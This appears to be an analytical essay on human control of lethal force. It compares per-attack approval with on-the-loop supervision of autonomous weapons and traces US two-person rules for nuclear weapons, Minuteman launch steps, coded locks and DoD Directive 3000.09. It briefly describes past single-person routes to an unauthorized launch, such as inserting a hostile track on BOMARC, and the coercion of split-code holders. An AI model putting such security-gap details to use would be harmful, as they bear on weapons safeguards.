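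In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that a system that finishes an action before anyone can intervene has in practice acted without authority. He proposes that the system pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort unless authorization arrives. Low-stakes, reversible actions, such as moving a sensor, could proceed without a pause. Because this is approval with a deadline, more good attacks fail, as the table shows.

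### Workload

A supervisor's time can run out even when each window is long enough. At 45 seconds per case, 60 cases an hour take 2,700 seconds, or 75% of the supervisor's time. Ninety cases take 4,050 seconds, which is longer than an hour.

A supervisor with a workload of 75% can still miss many cases, because they don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and each window is just long enough for a review that starts at once. During the 45 seconds that one review takes, an average of 0.75 other cases arrive, and their windows close before the supervisor can finish reviewing them. The supervisor therefore misses 0.75 cases for each one reviewed, or 43% of the total. The share is 53% at 90 cases an hour, and 11% even at 10 an hour, when the supervisor is idle most of the time. These shares would be higher if attacks came in salvos.

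Under an approval rule, the same cases wait in a queue. At 60 an hour, the average wait is a little over a minute, by the standard queueing formula for random arrivals. The approver can handle only 80 an hour, so at 90 an hour the queue grows by 10 every hour. Overload is easy to see because commanders complain that attacks are not being carried out. With a supervisor on the loop, unreviewed attacks proceed, and a commander who looks only at the pace of operations may not notice that supervision has failed.

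### What a second supervisor should be able to do

Suppose each of two supervisors misses a bad engagement 30% of the time, independently. If either can stop the engagement alone, it goes ahead only when both miss it, or 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If both must agree to stop it, it goes ahead when at least one misses it, or 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the time. Requiring agreement to stop an engagement therefore makes the pair worse than a single supervisor, who would miss 30%.

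An armed force that applies the two-person rule for nuclear weapons to a stop button would therefore make attacks harder to stop, the opposite of what it wanted. The rule makes the dangerous act hard to perform, and when a human is on the loop, the dangerous act is letting the attack continue. To keep the protection, planners should set the number of people needed to stop an attack to the number of objections that would block it under the approval rule. For a k-of-n rule, that number is n − k + 1. A rule that requires both of two people to approve thus corresponds to a stop button that either person can press, and a 3-of-5 quorum corresponds to one that needs any three of the five.

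Letting either supervisor stop an attack again increases wrongful refusals. If each supervisor independently stops 5% of good engagements, the pair halts 9.75% of them when either can act alone, compared with 0.25% when both must agree to stop. One disloyal or panicking supervisor can also switch off the defence. Armed forces can limit that damage by letting one person halt an engagement but requiring two to shut down the whole system. Resuming fire after a halt is an approval, so the ordinary two-person rule suits it.

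Dependence reduces the benefit here too. Under what Swain and Guttmann call high dependence, the second supervisor misses 65% of the bad engagements that the first one missed, so the pair misses 19.5% instead of 9%. If supervisors miss bad engagements because the window is too short for anyone to intervene, adding a second supervisor who watches the same screen doesn't help.

Two supervisors could instead split the cases, with whoever is free taking the next one. At 60 cases an hour, this reduces the share that nobody reviews from 43% to 14%. The formula was developed for planning telephone exchanges, where callers sometimes find all lines busy. But each case then has only one reviewer, so the same two people can't provide both a full double check and the extra capacity.

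### The case for supervision

Some attacks come too fast for a human to respond to. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against such attacks. If four missiles approach a ship and approving each shot takes 27 of the available 30 seconds, only one interceptor launches and three missiles get through. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* similarly argues that approving every interception during a mass drone attack can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire within a fraction of a second. Its example is Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without approval for each one.

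The formulas show when this argument succeeds. Switching from approval to supervision lets the unreviewed attacks proceed, both good and bad. If a share b of intended attacks is bad, approval is the better default when:

b × harm of a wrongful approval > (1 − b) × harm of a wrongful refusal

The term 1 − q cancels out, so the supervisor's reliability affects how much the choice matters but not which default is better. This assumes that bad attacks are as likely as good ones to get a timely review. If doubtful cases take longer to assess, as seems likely, a larger share of the unreviewed attacks will be bad, which favours requiring approval.

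During a confirmed missile attack, perhaps one intended engagement in 1,000 is a mistake. Approval is then better only if a wrongful shot does more than 999 times as much harm as a missile that gets through, which is implausible for a crewed ship. On a quiet day near a busy air route, nearly everything the system identifies as a missile may be something else. If 99 in 100 intended engagements are mistakes, supervision is better only if a missile that gets through does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful shot. The same ship should therefore switch between approval and supervision as the situation changes, even if its software stays the same.

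The argument is weaker for a drone that hunts vehicles. A delay may lose an opportunity to strike, and sometimes lives later on, but the drone's operators are rarely about to be hit. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) makes a similar distinction for control systems in general. It recommends approval for separate decisions with long intervals between them, and supervision for decisions that people may be too slow to make. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, also reject a single standard for all weapons. They would start from a higher level of human control because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. That seems right, since those who want less control must then show that time really is short.

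### Moving joint approval to activation

If the right default depends on the situation, somebody must judge the situation before anyone switches the weapon on. There is usually more time for this decision than there is during a single engagement, so two people can make it together. They might approve an order that sets an area, a duration, a class of target and a maximum number of shots. The ordinary two-person rule works here, because the weapon stays off unless both agree. Once it is on, either of them should be able to stop it.

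Michael Carey sets out a detailed version in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), though without a two-person rule. He argues that approving every attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Commanders would instead choose the weapon's program, including the target classes the weapon may attack, and divide the battlefield into cells. Each cell would have a risk rating, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. The drone would carry this map from launch and follow it without a link, using its own clock and navigation. If a cell's designation expired or the drone crossed a boundary, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation.

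Captains of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already choose among preset doctrines instead of approving every interception, and armies open and close "kill boxes", areas where forces may fire for a set time. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* likewise proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment.

Approving a class of targets instead of a specific attack gives up several protections. The approvers accept the weapon's error rate for every attack it makes. If it misidentifies 2% of its targets and makes 50 attacks, they should expect one wrongful attack on average, with a 64% chance of at least one. Capping the number of attacks lowers that risk, but reading the order more carefully does not. Approvers also need to know how the weapon will decide whether a target belongs to the class. Another Modern War Institute article argues that this preapproved engagement logic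 should be made explicit and testable before use.

Approval also goes out of date. Suppose an area is free of civilians when two officers approve it, and there is a 5% chance in each hour that some will enter. After twelve hours, the chance that civilians have entered is 46%. Approving a small area for a short time is close to approving a single attack. If the officers approve a large area for a long time, they may know little about what the weapon will hit.

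Even a current and accurate map can't include every fact about a particular target. A vehicle may be correctly classed as a tank even though its crew is trying to surrender or friendly troops captured it an hour ago. An officer who reviewed the attack might notice this, but officers who approved tanks as a class of target never see the vehicle.

Finally, a mistake in the order affects every attack under it. If the officers draw a box across an evacuation route, the same error could affect 50 attacks, whereas reviewing each attack separately would give someone repeated chances to notice it. Carey concedes that the hard part is drawing accurate designations and updating them as the fighting shifts. A record of who drew each boundary, and when, would help investigators afterwards. Carey also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome AI-drafted maps, as long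 as people make the final decisions. Two officers who sign such a map would depend on the same software.

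## Written rules: two-person control of nuclear weapons

American rules require two people at nearly every step in handling nuclear weapons, from storage to launch, but let the president alone decide on an attack. Both rules developed in the first two decades of the nuclear age, originally to keep the wrong person from using a weapon.

### Where the rule came from

Two-person control is older than nuclear weapons. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for Sandia National Laboratories, traces it to finance, where firms used it to protect valuables and limit their liability for losses.

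The US armed forces had little need of two-person control at first, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left the bombs in civilian custody unless the president transferred them. During the 1950s the services took custody of more and more weapons. Crews had inserted the nuclear core of an early bomb separately, but newer "sealed-pit" weapons came with the core already inside the high explosive. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified records, these weapons worried Sandia's engineers because many were on high alert, some were overseas where allied troops were about to train with them, and a person might set one off deliberately as well as by accident.

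Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, studied the risk of accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation in a memorandum of October 1958. He proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from arming outside the conditions of a real launch (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018, *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*). Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces Iklé's later recollection that a single airman might have been alone with a weapon at the time, and that he recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls. Iklé wrote that General Curtis LeMay then had every one of his recommendations carried out. This probably overstates what LeMay did, at least about the locks, which the heads of the services were still resisting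 some years later.

The Air Force required two people for work on some nuclear warheads by December 1959, although it has dated the two-person rule to 1962. *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, Ray's official history of Air Defense Command, describes the safeguards for BOMARC, a nuclear-armed anti-bomber missile that entered service in September 1959. Interim safety rules that December required a second person who understood the task to be present whenever anyone worked on a warhead. The command first called this the "buddy system" and later the "two-man concept". Ray was writing several years afterwards and may have applied the later name to the earlier practice. The practice was probably still not universal in October 1961, when Sandia was recommending a "two-man rule". The Air Force's 1962 date may mark a general regulation.

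Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, had its own two-person rule. In the *James F. Bond Sr. Interview, 26 February 2005* (2005), a veteran recalled that it required at least two authorized people whenever a weapon, or even a component, was out of secure storage. The command's bombers also got a second switch, mounted apart from the existing arming control, that another crew member had to use to confirm the intent to release a bomb. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. According to the National Security Archive's documents, the bomb did not detonate because one switch was set to "safe".

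BOMARC's later history shows that a rule can cover the launch controls but not the equipment behind them. A launch was supposed to require deliberate action at both the missile site and a distant direction center whose computer guided the missile. In January 1962 a safety survey found that one person with the right knowledge could launch the newer model alone, for instance by adding a track labelled as hostile to a computer tape. Ray recounts that the command posted two people at the vulnerable equipment while it looked for a remedy, which took until July 1963. The remedy was a dummy plug that blocked the data line at the missile site until the duty officer pulled it out. The plug had a red streamer at least ten inches long so that anyone could see whether it was in place.

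The Navy's Polaris A-3 submarine missile had a similar gap. A knowledgeable sailor could have caused a launch by tampering with the metal shields around the firing circuits. Fixing this across the fleet cost millions of dollars.

### What the Two-Person Concept requires

The U.S. Air Force long had a separate instruction on two-person control, AFI 91-104. Its last edition, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure. The Air Force then folded the rule into a broader instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it amended in 2022. The aim is now to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more realistic, because a watching partner can make a wrong act harder and riskier but not impossible.

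A team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorized for the task. Each member must have a reliability certificate and nuclear safety training, and must be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Two people with provisional certificates may not form a team. A guard who controls the entrance may not form a team with someone inside, and a specialist who does not qualify for the team may enter only with a full team as escort.

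The rule applies in "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in such a zone has had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague could not have reached anything important. The instruction also allows a member of a larger team to use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is. Treating opportunity as a violation makes sense because sabotage may leave no visible trace until much later.

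Each team member must act at once to stop an incorrect procedure, so a single objection is enough to halt the work. The team may deviate from the two-person rule if the safety rules for a particular weapon permit it, or if an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon's security. War exercises do not count as emergencies.

These requirements are stricter than having a second person in the room, but they still concern qualifications and presence. The Air Force asks that each partner be able to catch the other's mistakes but does not set a rate at which partners must catch them. Written requirements did not prevent the mistaken flight of six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in 2007.

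### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), amended in December 2024, set the main safeguards for the Minuteman III. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centers, each with a crew of two officers. A launch goes roughly as follows:

1. **Message.** The president's order goes to a senior military command, which sends the crews a short coded message. Both officers decode it.
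2. **Authentication.** A container in the control center holds sealed authenticators. It has two locks, one for each officer, so neither can open it alone. The officers compare the code in the message with the code under the seal, and both must find the order authentic before they go on.
3. **Enabling.** The crew enters an unlock code and sends a command that makes the missiles ready to accept a launch command. Until there is an authenticated order, the enable and launch switches must stay in their resting position.
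4. **Turning the keys.** The officers turn their launch switches together, which casts the crew's vote. The older Titan II missile also had switches too far apart for one person, as Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, notes.
5. **Second vote.** A crew in another control center goes through the same steps, and its vote completes the launch.

A vote from only one center starts a timer, which the Air Force must set to at least 30 minutes so that the other centers can notice the vote and cancel it. The rule implies that a lone vote takes effect if nobody cancels it in time, which would let a single surviving crew carry out a genuine order after an attack had destroyed the other centers. Minuteman thus combines approval by two centers with supervision of lone votes. The supervising crews have standing orders to begin cancelling as soon as they see signs of an unauthorized command.

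That protection works only if somebody can cancel the launch. At least two centers must therefore be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If one center could send a launch command that no other center could see and block, airmen must lock the missile's safety switch by hand.

When only one center in a squadron can still do this job, its crew loses the ability to launch. Its control panel may carry only the code for blocking a launch, and the panels that can launch stay at the main base or under two-person control. To restore the ability to launch, the Air Force sends a second crew to the same center, and both crews must authenticate an order. There are still four approvers, but they are all in one room, where they are easier to coerce and more likely to influence one another. At advanced levels of readiness, the remaining crew may keep its launch codes until the second crew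 arrives. The Air Force accepts more risk of a wrongful launch in a crisis to reduce the risk that a genuine order fails.

One of the two officers may sleep on duty, since the locked container and numbered seals on the important equipment take the place of a second observer. A two-person team inspects the seals at every change of crew, or every 24 hours if the crew stays longer. Both officers must be awake if the container is open, a seal is in doubt, the blast door is unsecured or, with narrow exceptions for senior commanders, a visitor is present.

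### Locks, split codes and screening

A two-person rule does not stop two people who agree to break it. For that case, the United States uses permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Without the code, the people guarding a weapon cannot readily use it, even if they all work together, and neither can an ally's army that overruns the base. Engineers at Sandia developed the devices for weapons stationed overseas and first called them "prescribed permission links". In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO.

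In an early version, two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit code. Each knew only two of the digits. The switch inside the weapon then took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock. A dishonest custodian had only 100 combinations to try, instead of 10,000.

The services, including the commanders of Strategic Air Command and of NATO's forces, opposed the locks. They worried that a lock would block an authorized launch if the code never arrived, disabling the weapon as surely as an enemy attack. The Navy accepted a removable part that a local commander kept until the decision to fire, but considered this procedure intolerable for submarine missiles because it made them less ready. The Army's Pershing II missile got a coded arming device only after William Stevens, a Sandia safety official, formally dissented from the deployment plan.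 Computerized exercises that ran the launch countdown and stopped one second before takeoff had alarmed him.

For Minuteman missiles, the Air Force divides knowledge as well as action among different people. No individual, courier team or installation team may hold a combination of codes and devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. People who have seen certain code values may not enter a launch site without an escort.

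The Air Force also separates knowledge of how to defeat the safeguards from access to a weapon. Stevens recognized in 1961 that the technical manuals were thorough enough to teach a saboteur how the weapons worked. He recommended cutting unnecessary detail from the manuals and giving them to fewer people. Under the 2020 instruction, people cleared for one category of information about weapons' vulnerability to unauthorized use may not serve on a two-person team with access to a weapon.

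Split codes can still fail if someone coerces both holders. Pedersen describes the 1983 robbery of a Brink's-Mat warehouse near London, where an employee told the robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over the guards, who gave in, and left with three tons of gold. Missile crews have better protection, partly because if attackers seized one control center, officers in other centers could still cancel the launch.

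Personnel screening is meant to keep such an insider off the team. It is the weakest of the measures that supplement the two-person rule because, unlike a lock, it depends on someone noticing a change in a colleague.

### Where the second consent stops

Two-person control ends sooner for some aircraft than for missiles. Ed Rasimus, a former Air Force fighter pilot, explained in *nuclear alert* (1999), an online discussion, that until the national leadership authorized release, the pilot of a single-seat aircraft on nuclear alert could approach it only with a second person. After that, the pilot was alone with the bomb. The 2020 instruction still covers single-seat aircraft with nuclear weapons, and bars pilots with provisional reliability certificates from flying them.

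No rule requires a crew to judge the target, either. For safety design, the U.S. Air Force treats targeting data that arrives through national command channels as valid on receipt. The system must protect the data from tampering, but others are responsible for judging whether the target is sensible.

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces this sole authority to 10 August 1945, when President Truman ordered that there be no further atomic bombings without his express permission. It became written policy in 1948. Truman's administration feared that generals would be too ready to use the bomb, so it relied on a single civilian as a safeguard. Wellerstein thinks the fear was justified at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more aggressive military advice. The arrangement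 protects against wrongful approval by anyone except the president.

William Perry, secretary of defense in the 1990s, has confirmed that the secretary is mainly an adviser and that a determined president could go around him, although many people believe the secretary must agree to a launch. Participants in a November 2017 congressional hearing discussed whether military commanders would refuse an unlawful order. Commanders would be obliged to refuse, but a reckless order could call for a strike that military lawyers had already approved, because the armed forces design their nuclear war plans to comply with the laws of war.

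### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering was a decorated rescue pilot who had served in Vietnam. In 1973, while training at Vandenberg Air Force Base, he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force took him off the course. He said he would carry out a lawful order but wanted to know what check existed on an unlawful one. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know. A board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

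Two arguments support the Air Force's answer. An underground crew has a coded message but no information about the crisis behind it, so whether it refused would have almost nothing to do with whether the order was wise. One crew's refusal would also achieve little. Any two of a squadron's five crews can launch, so blocking an order would require four crews to refuse.

But this only shows that the launch officer shouldn't do the checking. Wellerstein accepts that most people would not want a soldier in a silo to make the judgment, and asks who should make it instead. If people hope that a general or a cabinet member would refuse, he sees no good reason to leave that veto informal. Neither an adversary nor the president can predict an informal veto.

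### Pre-delegation

A president can also give others authority in advance, which strategists call pre-delegation. President Eisenhower approved instructions in the late 1950s that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or made reaching him impossible. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of them. The government does not disclose whether anything similar is in force today. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that pre-delegation is consistent with sole authority because a use counts as authorized as long as the permission ultimately comes from the president.

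Pre-delegation to five commanders would turn a 1-of-1 rule into a 1-of-6 rule in the quorum formula. If each person independently had a 30% chance of being dead or out of contact in a war, the chance that nobody could give a legitimate order would fall from 30% to 0.07%. If each also had a 1% chance of wrongly ordering an attack, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 1% to nearly 6%. Conditions on the delegation reduce that danger, since a commander who can reach the president has no authority to act. But the commander has to decide whether the conditions hold, probably during an attack and with poor communications.

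### Proposals for a second consent at the top

Several proposals would require members of Congress to approve a nuclear strike, but only for first use, meaning a strike before anyone else has used a nuclear weapon. In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums proposed that first use require prior authorization by Congress. Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested in 1975 requiring approval from a majority of a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders. A 2017 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require a declaration of war that expressly authorizes the strike.

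Other proposals would give more officials a role in launch orders. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter want every order to need the consent of the president's first two successors, usually the vice president and the Speaker of the House. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the attorney general confirm that an order is lawful and within the president's authority. A simpler proposal would give the secretary of defense a veto, which many people think the office already has.

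These officials would differ in how much protection they add. The president appoints the secretary of defense and the attorney general and can dismiss them, so they are likely to be highly dependent on the president, especially if chosen for loyalty. The president can't dismiss the vice president but usually picked that person too. The Speaker is elected separately and often belongs to the other party. By the reasoning above, this independence means the Speaker's consent would add the most protection but also be the hardest to get in time.

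The usual objection to requiring a second person's consent for a nuclear launch is that it would take too long. If hostile missiles are on their way, the president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch American missiles before they are destroyed in their silos. This objection is serious for retaliation but weak for most first strikes, because the president chooses when to launch them. It also depends on keeping weapons that are vulnerable to attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a critic of American launch procedures, proposed phasing out land-based missiles and relying on forces that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to decide so fast.

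Defenders of sole authority also argue that a second approver would weaken deterrence. An enemy might expect to block retaliation by killing one of the people whose consent is required, or might doubt that those people would ever agree to retaliate. Gronlund and her colleagues would let authority revert to the president alone if the other approvers could not be reached within a reasonable time. That largely removes the reason to attack them, but someone other than the president would need to verify that they could not be reached. Otherwise, a president could avoid the check by making little effort to call them.

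The constitutional objection is that the president is commander in chief, so Congress cannot give part of the command to someone else. Wellerstein considers this weak. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and does not mention nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act dealt with who could transfer weapons to the military, not who could order their use. His dismissal seems too strong when the country is already under attack, because repelling attacks is a core part of the president's role. Congress has a much better claim to authority over a first strike, which would usually start or transform a war.

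Wellerstein still has practical doubts about requiring Congress to approve a first strike. He thinks the supporters of these bills do not expect Congress ever to give that approval, so the bills would in effect ban first use. Asking for approval could itself set off an international crisis. Members of Congress have also at times been more warlike than the president, so involving them would not always restrain anyone. And a rule limited to first use would not cover a president who overreacted to a nuclear terrorist attack, or to a single missile that a small state launched but that broke up in flight.

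The best change would probably be to require a second civilian, whom the president can't dismiss, to approve the first use of nuclear weapons but not retaliation. Retaliation would remain as fast as it is now, and the rule would still cover the order that most worries critics, a strike the president chooses to launch when no attack is under way. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

### Russia and France

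Other nuclear states have tried versions of a rule requiring a second person's consent, although outsiders know less about their procedures. In Russia, according to Wellerstein, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a communications case for authorizing a strike, and a strike needs authorization from at least two of them. It is unclear whether the president has to be one of the two.

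If any two of the three officials are enough, Russia has a 2-of-3 quorum. The other two could then order a launch if the president died, but they could also do so without him while he was alive. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, such a quorum wrongly blocks 0.7% of good requests. If the president must be one of the two, that rises to about 5%, because his refusal or absence alone blocks an order. Wrongful approvals fall only slightly, from 0.03% to 0.02%. These figures assume that the three judge independently, which is doubtful when the president appoints the other two.

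In France, the president holds half of the codes and the head of the president's personal military staff holds the other half. Here too, Wellerstein could not establish whether the officer can start the process or only confirm it. Either way, a military officer appears to have a veto over an elected president. Britain has deliberately avoided this by giving its armed forces no discretion over a prime minister's order.

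A second consent also disappears if one person holds both posts. China is believed to require the heads of two committees to agree, but the same man headed both when Wellerstein was writing. Israel reportedly requires the consent of both the prime minister and the defence minister, and if the prime minister is also the defence minister, another minister takes the second role.

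## Written rules: human judgment in DoD Directive 3000.09

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow for human judgment somewhere in their use, but it does not require even one person, let alone two, to approve each attack. For some of these weapons, three senior officials must also agree before the Pentagon develops them, and three must agree again before troops receive them. Nuclear rules, by contrast, require joint approval for handling and launching a weapon.

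Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012. A 2017 revision changed only titles and references, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a new version in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, attributed the update to advances in technology and to changes in the department and the security environment. It described the core of the directive as unchanged.

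Observers disagreed about how much the new version mattered. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 but found no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The additions included ethical principles, a flowchart and an advisory working group. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the changes seemed intended to ease such weapons into service. Both views can be right, since a clear route to approval helps developers even if the standard stays the same. But the exemptions grew between the two versions, so Horowitz's description understates the change.

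### A standard for design

The Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that allows this judgment meets the requirement even if its commander and operator fail to exercise it. A separate rule requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. A supervisor who stops watching the display may break this second rule even though the weapon still meets the design requirement.

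The standard sets no minimum number of people. One commander may supply all the human judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, and nobody else has to approve that choice. Under the Air Force's nuclear instruction, by contrast, it is a violation for a lone person even to have the opportunity to tamper. An armed force could add a two-person rule to its own procedures for an autonomous weapon, but the directive doesn't require one.

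The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". It defines weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and sets out how officials may approve them. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the directive drops the word "human" before "operator" in its definitions, but this changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

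The directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so an autonomous jammer can fall under it. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which makes the status of some targeting software unclear. A program that ranks targets inside a drone's own control station is part of a weapon, but a program at headquarters that ranks targets for many weapons may not be. The CSIS proposal to treat such software as a weapon system would close that gap.

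### Limits on time, area and failure

Most of the standard's content comes from several more specific requirements. A weapon must complete engagements within the timeframe and geographic area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

The Department of Defense's original text limited an attack's duration but not its area, and required the weapon only to "seek" further input. The 2023 text uses "obtain", which is better because a drone that asks for instructions over a jammed link has sought input without obtaining any, and now may not continue the attack. The directive thus requires approval for any attack that exceeds its limits, even by a weapon that otherwise needs no approval.

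But the limits depend on what the commander intends, and the directive sets no maximum. The rule guards against a weapon that strays from its orders but does little about orders that are too broad. A munition that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours complies if its commander intended such a search. If civilians have a 5% chance of entering the area each hour, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that some arrive during the search is 26%.

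Testing must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The 2012 directive required tests and training to "ensure" this, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence". The change is realistic, because no test can rule out every failure, but the directive doesn't put a number on sufficient confidence. A service that wanted to be 95% confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 100 would need about 300 realistic trials without a mistake, or about 3,000 for fewer than one in 1,000. The trials would also have to resemble the war in which troops later use the weapon, and nobody can guarantee that they will.

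Weapons that use AI must pass tests confirming that they are robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data. Later changes to a weapon require further testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The report is fair about the lack of detail, since the directive requires testing but leaves the methods to other offices.

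The 2023 glossary also defines what it means to minimize failures. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and need not reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The definition makes explicit that a weapon that never fires has also failed, so it addresses the conflict between wrongful approval and wrongful refusal, which the 2012 glossary did not. Who decides what level is acceptable, and for whom, remains open.

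The directive requires an interface that trained operators readily understand. The interface should make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A good display helps operators notice and understand an engagement sooner, which leaves them more time to veto it. But the directive sets no minimum time for a veto.

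### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that does not fall under an exemption needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing and upkeep, joins them for the second. Under the 2012 version of the directive, one group of three officials conducted both reviews, and it included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs instead of the vice chairman.

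Each review is a 3-of-3 quorum, so any one official can block a weapon. A weapon that reaches the troops has six approvals from four offices. These are the main things the officials must verify:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations with the real interface, tactics and training show that it works |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits | No separate item |
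| Risk to people and things other than the target | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

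The officials check the risk to bystanders as a separate item only in the first review, when the evidence is mostly a design and a plan. They can still consider it before fielding, as part of the test results and the legal review, but it would make more sense to list it separately then too.

In both reviews, they must also check that any AI is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Compliance with related guidance is uneven. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, four reported requirements that did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

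Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do a lot of work on a weapon before they need the officials' approval. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental. It can still use the weapon in tests and exercises without that review.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. If a team retrains a drone's recognition software every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage, each update may look too minor to need one, even though the tenth version differs greatly from the one the officials saw.

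With the error rates used earlier, three independent approvers would let through one bad weapon in a million, and three completely dependent ones would let through one in 100. The three offices have different expertise and interests, which makes their judgments more independent. But they all answer to the same secretary of defense, and the same working group supports each review, so a mistake in its advice could mislead all three officials. The review is also a poor substitute for a second person during an attack, because the officials never see a target. If they overlook a flaw in the way a munition identifies trucks, every copy of the munition will have it.

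Outsiders can't settle the matter by looking at results. DefenseScoop (2024) found that Pentagon officials had been reluctant to disclose which weapons had gone through the review since the 2023 update, or what the reviewers decided. Even a record without refusals would be hard to interpret, because the reviewers might approve everything or the armed services might drop doubtful weapons before submitting them.

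### Weapons exempt from the review

Most weapons with autonomous functions never reach the three officials. The armed service that wants a weapon first judges whether it needs the review. If the service considers the weapon exempt, it must document its reasons, and it can ask the working group for advice. No quorum checks this initial classification, which determines whether the three officials review the weapon at all.

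The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, if they select only materiel as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel
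- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming

An exemption removes only the senior review. These weapons still have to meet the design standard, undergo testing and pass a legal review.

Materiel means equipment as opposed to people, so a supervised weapon that selects people as targets is outside the exemptions. The directive does not ban such a weapon, and the three officials could approve it. A weapon that targets only materiel can still kill people, because a crewed aircraft is presumably materiel and shooting one down kills the people inside.

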